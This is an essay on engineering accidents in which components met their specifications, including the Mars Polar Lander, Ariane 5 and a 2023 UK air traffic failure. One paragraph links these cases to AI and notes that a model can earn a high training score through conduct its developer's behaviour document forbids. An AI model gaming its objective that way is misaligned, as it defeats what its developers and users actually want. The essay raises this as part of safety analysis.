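# Accidents in which every component met its specification, and what they imply for aligned AI

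## What it means for a component to meet its specification

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa airliner touched down so lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw that its flight computer did not register the landing and prevented the pilot from using reverse thrust to slow down. The computer had followed its rule, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing two people.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses the crash, which had several causes, to show how a rule that looks sound can go wrong. Reverse thrust is especially dangerous in the air, so designers want it to work only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense whether the aircraft is on the runway, so in Easterbrook's simplified version it enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are pulsing. This works as long as the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on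 the runway, but they may not turn when the runway is wet.

Two branches of engineering study accidents of this sort. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what people need from a system and writing down what its parts must do. System safety is the study of how whole systems cause harm. They share a small vocabulary. A *component* is a part of a larger system that engineers can specify and test alone, such as a sensor, a program or an AI model. A *requirement* is what people need to be true in the world, such as "reverse thrust works only on the runway". A *specification* is the written statement of what one component must do, given its inputs. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world or the system's users, such as "the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway", that must be true for meeting the specification to satisfy the requirement. A *component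 failure* occurs when a component does not do what its specification says. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. For example, an aircraft rolling fast without reverse thrust is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on how much runway is left.

Easterbrook notes that a 1998 standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, does not distinguish requirements from specifications, and many engineers use "requirements" for a component's written instructions. This usage matters later, when the question is which document a component satisfied.

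### The condition K, S ⊢ R

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, stated how the three kinds of statement must fit together in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Let R be the requirements, S the specification and K the domain assumptions (K for "knowledge"). Then

K, S ⊢ R

must hold, where ⊢ means that one can prove what stands on the right from what stands on the left. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson count the work as finished. The customer has accepted R as expressing everything wanted. Someone has checked that K is true of the environment. S keeps to matters that the machine shares with its environment, and does not constrain the environment or refer to the future. There is a proof of R from K and S. And there is a proof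 that S and K are consistent, since from a contradiction anything follows, and an S that contradicted K would "prove" any requirement at all.

Only the last two conditions are proofs. Zave and Jackson call the checks on R and K informal, so a valid proof can depend on a belief that someone only reviewed and found plausible.

The restriction on S is why so much depends on K. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which uses E for what the joint paper calls K, gives the example of a lift. The controller cannot sense where the car is. It can switch a motor, and it can read a sensor that is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below a floor and 0.25 inches above it. Jackson adds that a rising car stops 8 inches after the motor switches off. So the controller cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor. Suppose that a nearly empty car, helped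 up by its counterweight, coasts for 10 inches instead. It stops 1.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips, even though the controller sent every command as specified.

### Three ways to have an accident while S holds

In a hypothetical example, a controller unlocks a train's doors and uses a speed sensor on one axle to detect whether the train has stopped.

- R: the doors are open only while the train is standing still.
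- S: the controller sends "unlock" only while the sensor reads "stopped".
- K1: the doors are open only while the controller is sending "unlock".
- K2: the sensor reads "stopped" only while the train is standing still.

To prove R, take any moment when the doors are open. By K1, the controller is sending "unlock", so by S the sensor reads "stopped", and therefore by K2 the train is standing still.

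*K is false.* The driver brakes hard on an icy rail, and the wheels lock and slide. The sensor's own specification is to report whether the axle is turning. The axle is not turning, so the sensor correctly reads "stopped", the controller correctly unlocks the doors, and the train is doing 30 kilometres an hour. K2 was false. (K1 is shaky too: real doors take a few seconds to close, and a train can pull away in that time.)

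*S lacks a clause.* Suppose the railway also needs the doors to open only at a platform, and R includes this but S does not. When the train halts at a red signal on a bridge, the doors unlock. Every assumption is true and R is the right requirement, but R cannot be proved from K and S. An engineer could find this fault at a desk by attempting the proof.

*R is wrong.* The engineers add the platform clause, and the proof succeeds. Then a train catches fire between stations, and the doors stay locked, as R requires. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives these two safety constraints for an automated train door: the doors must not open unless the train has stopped in line with a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency. Someone has to resolve that conflict before writing S, because the controller has no way to resolve it.

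Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give much the same list for systems that learn from data. They treat a failure as evidence that the domain assumptions are incomplete, that the requirements are underspecified or unrealistic, or that the specification does not adequately implement the requirements. They varied pedestrians and weather in a driving simulator to find cases where an automatic braking system did not brake as it should. These included people crossing from left to right, bad weather, and children, who look small to the camera.

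*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines *verification* as the question "did we build the system right" and *validation* as "did we build the right system?" In Easterbrook's account, verification covers whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R if K holds. Validation covers whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain. The bridge accident was therefore a failure of verification, while the icy rail and the fire were failures of validation. A computer could in principle do the verification if the documents were precise enough, but validation depends on judgement about the world, and two competent people can disagree about it.

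Kroll and colleagues are less hopeful about both checks. They think neither generally captures how the assembled system will behave in use, because each depends on someone having anticipated the conditions of use. Easterbrook's scheme looks broader, since half of his verification concerns R and therefore the world outside the machine. But he concedes that people usually do that half by hand, if at all.

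### Failure, interaction and the limits of spare parts

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, classifies accidents by whether a part failed. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts stop meeting their specifications. In a *component-interaction accident*, the harm comes from the combined behaviour of parts that have not failed. Her standard example of the second kind is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

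This distinction depends on the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, we would not say that the brakes failed. The door controller on the icy rail was also perfectly reliable. Unreliable behaviour can sometimes improve safety. Operators who ignore a written procedure are unreliable in this sense, but they occasionally prevent an accident that the procedure would have caused.

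This is why backup components help with some accidents and not with others. Suppose a flight computer breaks at random on one flight in 1,000. If a second computer breaks independently of the first, both fail on about one flight in a million. Now suppose both run the same program, and it contains an error triggered by an unusual input that turns up on one flight in 500. Both computers receive that input, so both go wrong. With n copies, a random breakdown rate of p and a triggering input at rate q, the chance of losing every copy is roughly pⁿ + q. Adding copies reduces only pⁿ. Software does not wear out, so its errors are all design errors and belong in q. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup computer, which shut down on the same input as the primary.

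Making the copies differ is one possible protection, but it is itself a design that can contain errors. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in flight testing was in the extra code for managing the two versions, while the control software itself worked perfectly. This single case does not show that different versions never help.

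Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examined five losses from the late 1990s and concluded that "in most cases" the software or hardware components operated according to their specifications, and that their combined behaviour caused the losses. Her own summaries of the five only partly support this. Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander fit, at least as she reads them. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file used by the ground software held thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. A Milstar military satellite reached a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the launcher's navigation software. Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, after a series of errors in changing ground software and carrying out manoeuvres. In the last three cases somebody made a mistake in producing or operating a component, and only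 a generous reading would count that component as having met its specification.

The Milstar launcher's navigation program could still be said to have met its specification, since it may have done its arithmetic correctly on the constant it was given. That depends on whether the constant counts as part of the component. Leveson's more modest claim, that in all five cases the software did something wrong rather than simply stopping, holds either way.

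### Which document, written by whom?

The Milstar case points to a serious objection. We can say of almost any accident that every component met its specification, if we choose the right documents to count as the specifications. In the extreme case, if a program's source code counts as its specification, no program has ever failed to meet its specification. Conversely, if every component's specification includes "the aircraft shall not crash", every crash is a component failure.

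A 1995 accident shows how easily one can choose a different specification and reach a different verdict. The pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo, which their approach chart identified as R. One of them typed R into the flight management system, where it stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The system behaved correctly according to its own database but not according to the pilots' chart. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between the pilot's request and the wrong entry, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard, and observes that choosing only one may reflect more on the person choosing than on the accident. She is discussing causes, but the same applies to choosing a specification.

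Moving the boundary of K has the same effect. Bennaceur and colleagues count a simulated failure against the system only if it occurs in conditions within the agreed domain, and they treat extreme fog as a sign that nobody had drawn the boundary clearly enough. This is reasonable before an accident, but afterwards it makes it easy to reclassify a system's failure as someone's use of the system outside its limits.

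The objection is right about the bare phrase "met its specification", so the phrase should be replaced, for each accident, by a statement of which document is meant, who wrote it, and whether the component satisfied it. The document should have existed before the accident and told the people who built the component what to build. The author matters because the component's builders, the engineers responsible for the whole system, the customer and a regulator may each have written something different, and a component can satisfy one document while breaching another. Often a component satisfies a document only in part. Sometimes there is no document, and then, as Leveson points out, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable where nobody has specified or assumed anything. Experts also disagree over particular cases. Jackson cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as a relatively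 straightforward programming error, whereas Kroll and colleagues use it to illustrate overconfidence in a design and poor assessment of risk.

It is harder to tell whether an AI model met its specification, because the model learns its behaviour in training instead of having it written line by line. The *training objective* is the score or reward that training pushes the model to increase. A *behaviour document* is a developer's published text on how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A model can earn a high score through conduct that the behaviour document forbids, so whether it met its specification has to be judged separately for the objective and for the document. *Intent alignment* is different from both. A model has it when it tries to do what the people it serves want, rather than satisfy the letter of an instruction or a score. Kaindl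 and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, treat the choice of goals for a very capable AI as a requirements problem, and warn that such a system must not create hazards "even if none of its functions has a failure". Kroll and colleagues treat a model's score on an alignment benchmark as a property of one component. They think such properties are necessary but do not establish that the system in which the model works is safe.

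## Mars Polar Lander, 1999: a signal the requirements left out

Leveson's standard example of an accident without a component failure is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent a signal from the surface. Two small probes, Deep Space 2, travelled on the same carrier and were lost the same day. Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project.

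Two groups investigated the loss. JPL appointed a Special Review Board, chaired by JPL's own John Casani, which reported in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), also cited as JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*. A second team reviewed the whole Mars programme for NASA's Administrator and reported in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). Both reports name the same probable cause, but this is weaker confirmation than two separate inquiries would give, because the second team's job included overseeing the board's inquiry, and NASA's longer *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) lists Casani among that team's consultants.

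### The last minute of the descent

The lander was to come down first on a parachute and then on twelve small engines. Each of its three legs had a Hall effect sensor, a magnetic device that produces a voltage when the leg touches the ground. The flight software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. To save time, the software needed a signal from only one leg to cut them.

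In the JPL board's reconstruction, the legs sprang out at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. The jolt made at least one sensor signal a touchdown for a few hundredths of a second, and the software stored the signal. The legs were fully out 4 minutes 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere. At about 5 minutes 16 seconds the radar detected a height of 40 metres, which was the cue for the software to start acting on touchdown signals. It acted on the stored one and shut down the engines. (Thomas Young, who chaired the independent team, put the leg deployment at about 4.8 kilometres in a briefing that Spaceflight Now reported. The discrepancy does not matter here, because the stored signal never expired.)

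The speed of impact is easy to check. The board puts the lander's speed at 40 metres at about 13 m/s, and Martian gravity at three-eighths of the Earth's, or 3.7 m/s². Ignoring the thin air,

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6 m/s

This agrees with the board's figure of 22 m/s, although one passage of its report gives about 20. The fall would have taken a little over two seconds. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 m/s, so the lander hit the ground with roughly 80 times the energy its designers had planned for. An earlier version of the requirements set the threshold at 12 metres, but that would probably not have saved the lander. Even if it had fallen from a standstill at that height, it would have hit the ground at 9.4 m/s.

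### The stored signal

The board's report includes a flow diagram of the touchdown logic. Simplified, and with shorter names for the variables, it comes to this:

```
at the start:  landed = false, healthy = true, enabled = false

every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    previous = current
    current  = sensor reading        (true means touchdown)
    if previous and current:
        landed = true
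    if landed and healthy and enabled:
        stop the engines

once, when the radar detects 40 metres:
    for each leg:
        if previous and current:
            healthy = false
    enabled = true
```

When the legs spring out, the jolt makes a sensor read true twice in a row, and `landed` becomes true. The software doesn't stop the engines yet because `enabled` is still false. Once the jolt dies away, the sensor correctly reads false again, but nothing sets `landed` back to false. At 40 metres the software checks whether the sensor is stuck on, finds that it isn't, and treats it as healthy. Then `enabled` becomes true, and on the next pass all three conditions for stopping the engines are met.

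Engineers corrected the program for the next lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line just before the test of the two readings:

```
    landed = false
```

This line discards the previous result every 10 milliseconds, so `landed` is true only if the latest two readings both show a touchdown.

The false signal could stop the engines only if it lasted long enough to produce two readings in a row. In tests of the lander's own legs and of an engineering model, its mean duration ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two consecutive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those durations, it depends on when the readings fall. A 12-millisecond signal has about one chance in five, but any one of the three legs could stop the engines, so if all three produced such signals, the chance would rise to nearly a half (1 −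 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Using three sensors protected the lander if one failed to detect touchdown, but made it more likely that a false signal would stop the engines.

After the loss, engineers twice deployed the legs of the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The legs produced false touchdown signals lasting 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first run and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second, so each run had at least one signal long enough to stop the engines. The board called it almost certain that at least one leg of the lost lander had produced a false touchdown signal that the software accepted.

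### Which specification the software met

The published accounts are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. NASA's independent team found no software requirement to clear spurious signals before using the sensors to decide that the lander had landed. Leveson, closely following the JPL board's wording, writes that the software did have to guard against a premature touchdown signal, but that the software requirements did not describe these events. To reconcile the accounts, one has to distinguish between two documents, both of which the board reproduces in part.

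A September 1996 change to the system-level requirements document required the lander to start reading the sensors before it entered the atmosphere. This would keep the processor's workload constant, since sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions. The same requirement stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a figure that the project later raised to 40. Engineers left out the clause about height when they carried the system requirements over into the software requirements specification, the document that defined what the programmers had to build.

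| | System requirements | Software requirements specification | Program as flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 100 times a second, starting before entry | 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing | Complied with both |
| Early data | No use above 12 m, later 40 m | No such clause | Stored a touchdown from readings at about 1,500 m |
| Faulty sensors | Test each sensor before using its data | On enabling, mark as bad any sensor that reads touchdown twice running | Complied with the software specification |
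| Deciding that the lander is down | Two successive readings from one sensor | Two consecutive readings from any good sensor | Complied, with readings about a minute old |

So the program met the software specification but breached the system requirements. It arguably breached them twice, because it used the early readings to set `landed` before it tested the sensors. The board treated the momentary false signal as characteristic of the sensors, so on its account they had not failed.

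Even the first half of that verdict depends on taking the software specification literally. It required two consecutive readings without stating how recent they had to be, and a careful programmer might have thought it obvious that they should be current. Leveson argues that any real-time software should check whether its inputs are reasonable. The JPL board was harsher, writing that the software "was not properly implemented". The claim that every component met its specification is therefore fair for this accident if "specification" means the document the programmers worked from. The mechanical engineers had seen the false signal, but the software engineers did not know of it, so whether the gap was a missing clause in S or a false assumption in K depends on whose knowledge counts.

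Leveson notes that the published part of the software specification does not mention what the software should *not* do, although she warns that such a small sample may be misleading. She says industry standards often forbid such negative requirements, even though they are the natural way to state a safety constraint. The lander's documents fit her complaint fairly well. The system requirements contained two prohibitions. In the software specification, the one on using a failed sensor became an instruction to rely on "good" sensors, and the one on using early data was left out.

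The missing clause would probably have prevented the loss, though less surely than the missing line of code. The board says only that its absence *may* have led the designers to let the software record a touchdown too early. The clause's writers meant it to cover failed sensors and momentary signals, but mentioned neither. A programmer could have argued that storing a reading is not "using" it, since the software could not stop the engines above 40 metres anyway. The wording "ignore the false touchdown signals that occur when the legs deploy" would have ruled out that argument.

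### Why the checks missed it

Restoring the clause would also have helped because testers check a program against its written requirements. This one was missing from both the software specification and the list for system testing. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that no test plan for the software, the subsystem or the system called for a check of immunity to momentary signals. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) illustrates the general point with Schiaparelli, another Mars probe, which cut its parachute free too early. If a software specification does not allow for an unusually large measurement, there is no reason to expect that verifying the software against it will reveal the problem.

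People on the project knew about the false signal from a leg test on 16 June 1997. When engineers met to review the touchdown code on 30 June, the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The JPL board thinks he would probably have known about the signal and could have told the programmers. It also suggests that telling the systems engineer might not have helped, because he or she may have thought the ban on early data already dealt with it.

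Many of the project's key technical areas each depended on a single person, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods. The independent team estimated that the lander and its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, were underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

The software passed a test that simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. It marked the sensor as bad and ignored it, and the engines stopped correctly when another sensor detected the ground. This gave the engineers some confidence, but the sensor that probably destroyed the lander was behaving as usual, not broken in this way.

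A better test took place on 4 June 1998, when the team deployed the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown software running. But the sensors had been wired from an incorrect drawing and gave the software no usable signal. The team discovered this when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and nothing happened. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got a touchdown signal. They did not repeat the leg deployment, the only one of the two tests that could have shown a touchdown signal arriving when it should not.

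The problem could still have been caught after NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, when JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander as well. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event, such as a crash, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. One cause they identified was a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. Lockheed Martin then described how the software was designed and tested, and according to the JPL board, this description left the experts with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

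The experts were right to ask how the software would handle early signals, but they should not have accepted a description of its design as the answer. The description showed only that the designers intended the software to ignore such signals. Feeding it a brief false signal would have shown whether it did. An engineer later did this by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, let go on realising the mistake, and was surprised when the software stopped the engines anyway. The investigation that followed uncovered the flaw.

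The JPL board recommended drawing up a fault tree for the whole system early in every project, which nobody had formally done for this lander before launch. Leveson objects that fault trees were developed for parts that wear out at random, and are not very effective against errors of design. In this case, though, the experts' fault tree did name the right event. (STPA, which a later section applies to the engine-stop command, looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.)

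### How strong is the evidence?

The lander radioed back no measurements (telemetry) during its descent, because the project had decided to spend nothing on work that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. The JPL board found this decision defensible for the project but not for the Mars programme, which needed to learn from each landing. Casani (2000), *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, calls the evidence for a premature shutdown "compelling" but says other causes remain possible because there are no flight data to support it.

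The board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and rated seven plausible, meaning only that it could not rule them out. Besides the engine shutdown, these include a micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield, a loss of control as propellant shifted between the tanks, and a landing on ground that was too steep. Another is that the parachute or its casing came down on top of the lander, which had a probability of about 1 per cent in simulations.

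If the lander reached the stage of descending on its engines, the independent team wrote, it is "almost certain" that the engines shut down too early. Tests of the legs and the software support this, but nobody knows whether the lander got that far. The loss of the two probes raises some doubt, because they were due to separate before the lander entered the atmosphere, and the touchdown software cannot explain why they sent no signal. If the carrier had failed to release the lander and the probes, that single fault would account for all three losses. The board could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the release circuits had worked in tests before launch. The probes could also plausibly have failed for separate reasons, as the independent team concluded that they had not been adequately tested and were not ready for launch. Engineers reproduced the lander's software flaw on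 the ground, so the flaw is established whatever caused the loss.

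## Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996: software reused on a different rocket

Investigators had much better evidence about the first Ariane 5 than about Mars Polar Lander. The rocket took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996, transmitted measurements until a few seconds after it broke up, and fell in pieces on swamp and savanna near the launch pad. Searchers recovered both of its inertial reference units, which measured its movement and orientation, and engineers read out their memories.

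The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, set up an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), came out about six weeks after the accident. The Board considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt", and simulations using the flight's actual trajectory reproduced the units' failure.

### Forty seconds of flight

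The two inertial units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The active unit sent angles and velocities to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. The main computer was supposed to switch to the backup if it detected that the active unit had failed.

Times in this table count from the command to ignite the main engine.

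| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of their alignment program still to run |
| about 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The backup unit stops |
| about 0.05 s later | The active unit stops for the same reason and sends diagnostic data |
| immediately afterwards | The main computer swings the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's nozzle, to their limits |
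| 39 s | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 s | The alignment program would have ended |

The alignment program works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands on the pad. It also calculates the *horizontal bias*, a value that indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. At 36.7 seconds the horizontal bias was too large to convert. The processor raised an exception, the signal that it cannot carry out an instruction, and the program had no code to handle it. As its specification required after any exception, the unit reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor.

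The active unit's last output was a pattern of bits describing the fault. The main computer treated part of this pattern as flight data and made a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the boosters tore away from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers had intended.

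The alignment program had served no purpose since lift-off. If the horizontal bias had stayed within range for another ten seconds, the program would have ended by itself.

### Decisions that made sense on Ariane 4

The units and their software were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, an earlier and quite different rocket. On Ariane 4, the engineers had a good reason to keep the alignment program running. The rocket's inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and four seconds later the rocket started operations that took hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between the two, the launch team could try again the same day, but a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close. The engineers therefore let the program run for 50 seconds, which gave the ground equipment time to regain control. The launch team used this feature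 once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", and the Board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The Board doubted that the program should run after lift-off on any rocket, since it is designed for a stationary rocket and treats real movement as sensor error.

Engineers left out the protection deliberately, to save processing time. The project aimed to use at most 80% of the processor's capacity, and every extra check would add to the load. The engineers examined each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk in conversions. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or would stay far below the maximum. Project partners at several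 contractual levels agreed to this decision.

The belief was true for Ariane 4, whose horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the 40 seconds of flight in which the program ran. However, the Board found no evidence that engineers had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that they had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. Ariane 4's wide margin may have kept a weak analysis from causing a failure.

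Ariane 5 accelerated harder at first and built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The Board's public report does not include the formula for the horizontal bias, but if the bias is proportional to horizontal velocity, Ariane 4 would have reached only about 6,550 at the same point in its flight that Ariane 5 passed the limit of 32,767. An engineer could fairly have called that a large margin and used the processor's time for something else. The domain assumption that the horizontal bias would stay below the limit while the alignment program ran became false when the unit moved to a different rocket, although nobody had changed the conversion code.

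### The trajectory missing from the tests

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial system, which largely explains why testing did not reveal the problem. The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than the rocket would meet, but nobody tested them with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. According to Lions's board, such a test would have exposed the fault.

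A second opportunity came at a facility that simulated complete flights, with much of the rocket's real equipment connected. The project originally planned to include the inertial units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, for four reasons. The units were supposed to have passed their own tests already, and the facility's electronics could not imitate their measurements precisely enough. Engineers could simulate a unit's failure only with a model. The real units also worked in steps of 1 millisecond, and the facility in steps of 6. The Board considered these arguments technically valid but thought the project should have accepted a less accurate simulation in order to include the real units. Because it did not, engineers tested the real units and the trajectory only separately.

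The inertial system's specification did not list the limits that came from its design. If it had, reviewers could have compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory and found the fault on paper. For this reason, the Board wanted such a list to be compulsory for every device on which a mission depends.

### Why two units gave no protection

The Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". The rule suits a random breakdown in one unit, but neither of Flight 501's units had a hardware fault, and the same number overflowed in both. The backup stopped first, so when the active unit also stopped, the main computer had no working unit to switch to. Neither unit could restart, because recalculating the rocket's attitude (its orientation) is too difficult once a unit's processor has stopped.

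The Board attributed the rule to a belief that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault. It preferred to assume that software is faulty until shown to be correct, and it recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. That would probably have worked on Flight 501, because the rocket did not need the horizontal bias in flight, and a unit could have abandoned that calculation and continued to send good attitude data. It is riskier as a general rule, because a unit with a hardware fault may send plausible but wrong data and should then be stopped.

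ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement issued with the Board's findings, lists the agency's planned changes. The alignment program would stop after lift-off, a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor, and engineers would test the units' electronics on real trajectories. Any one of these changes would probably have saved the flight.

### Which document did the units satisfy?

The Board found that, in making the units shut down, the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The overflow breached no stated requirement that the Board identified, because the units' specification did not include the trajectory on which it occurred. The units did fail to provide attitude data for the whole flight, which the rocket plainly needed. The claim that the inertial units met their specification is therefore well supported, provided that "specification" means the document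 their supplier received.

It is harder to judge whether the main computer met its specification. A failing unit was required to report its failure on the same data link that carried the flight data, and the Board does not explain what the main computer's own specification required it to do with such a report. The computer treated the report as a measurement, which may have violated its specification or may have happened because the specification did not cover the case.

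Even so, the Board concluded that "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial system had caused the loss. Other engineers soon disputed this description.

### The dispute over the cause

Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, accepted the Board's sequence of events but rejected its diagnosis of a software error. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996), he argues that programmers can choose the size of a variable that is purely internal to their program. But the horizontal bias depends on how fast the rocket moves, so in his view the engineers responsible for the whole system had to supply its range. He adds that if an electronic circuit had done the conversion, with the same 16 bits for its result, the flight would have failed in the same way. The Board would then presumably have blamed a hardware error,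 which would have been no more informative.

Le Lann argues that the real faults were made earlier, when engineers were working out what the system had to do. He says nobody listed all the quantities that the computers shared with the outside world, stated when the alignment program was allowed to run, or specified how an inertial unit might fail. He also criticises the reliance on two identical units, but concedes that more copies would not have saved this flight.

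His argument has weaknesses. He describes the horizontal bias as a value that steers the nozzles, but the Board calls it an indicator of alignment precision. He also exaggerates in saying that the Board's recommendations are almost exclusively about software engineering, since the Board asked for trajectory data in specifications, tests of the complete system, and clearer authority among the partners. His proposed remedy, a method for proving a system's design correct before anyone builds its parts, came from his own research group, though he admits that such methods were too new for anyone to be blamed for not using them. But his main point still holds, because a programmer who had read every line of the code but knew nothing of the new trajectory could not have known that the conversion would fail.

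Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer blamed the way the project reused the software. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the accident a "reuse specification error". They propose that each reusable piece of code should carry a contract, a statement in the code itself of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For the conversion, they suggest the condition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. The limit did appear in a document, they write, but in an obscure part of it and nowhere in the code. With a contract, a competent quality team would have checked every use of the routine against the condition and found that Ariane 5 violated it. They think this would "probably" have prevented the crash. (Meyer had a commercial interest, since his company sold tools for Eiffel, a programming language with contracts built in.)

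Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, was not persuaded. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) points out that the suggested contract is itself wrong. The contract applies to a number that is already an integer, but the overflow happened during the conversion to an integer. It also sets no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that people who write contracts can make errors too.

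Garlington's other objections are more serious. Developers who considered an overflow improbable might never have written the contract. If they had, a reviewer at the supplier would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to check it, and the partners had deliberately left that out. A test of the complete system would have exposed the fault without any contracts. Jézéquel replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. In an online exchange with another critic, Samuel Mize, Meyer wrote that it would be silly to claim that only one method could have found the flaw.

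Contracts would have helped little during the flight. Jézéquel and Meyer concede that engineers would probably have switched the checks off because the processor had limited capacity. If the checks had stayed on, a violated contract would have raised an exception, and the units' specification required them to shut down after any exception.

To find the fault on paper, somebody had to combine the limit of 32,767, which the people who knew the unit could state, with the new trajectory, which the rocket's designers could state. Jézéquel and Meyer explain how people lost track of the limit, and Le Lann explains why nobody asked for the trajectory. ESA promised to improve communication between equipment teams, who would report how their devices behave, including when they fail, and system engineers, who would tell those teams how the rocket will use the devices.

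The missing trajectory explains more than the missing contract. It explains why the false assumption survived and much of why testing didn't catch it, and a contract would have been hard to check without the trajectory. The Board's reading is still needed to explain why an error in a calculation the rocket no longer used could shut down its guidance. Jézéquel and Meyer largely ignore the shutdown rule, although changing that rule alone might have saved the flight.

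### Two identical systems stop over Britain, August 2023

Twenty-seven years later, British air traffic control lost a primary system and its identical backup within about 20 seconds. NATS (En Route), or NERL, which runs air traffic control over the UK, used a program to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. On the morning of 28 August 2023, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate, whose final report is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

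A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes the plans, had added waypoints to this one, as it normally does. The British program found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The program therefore placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

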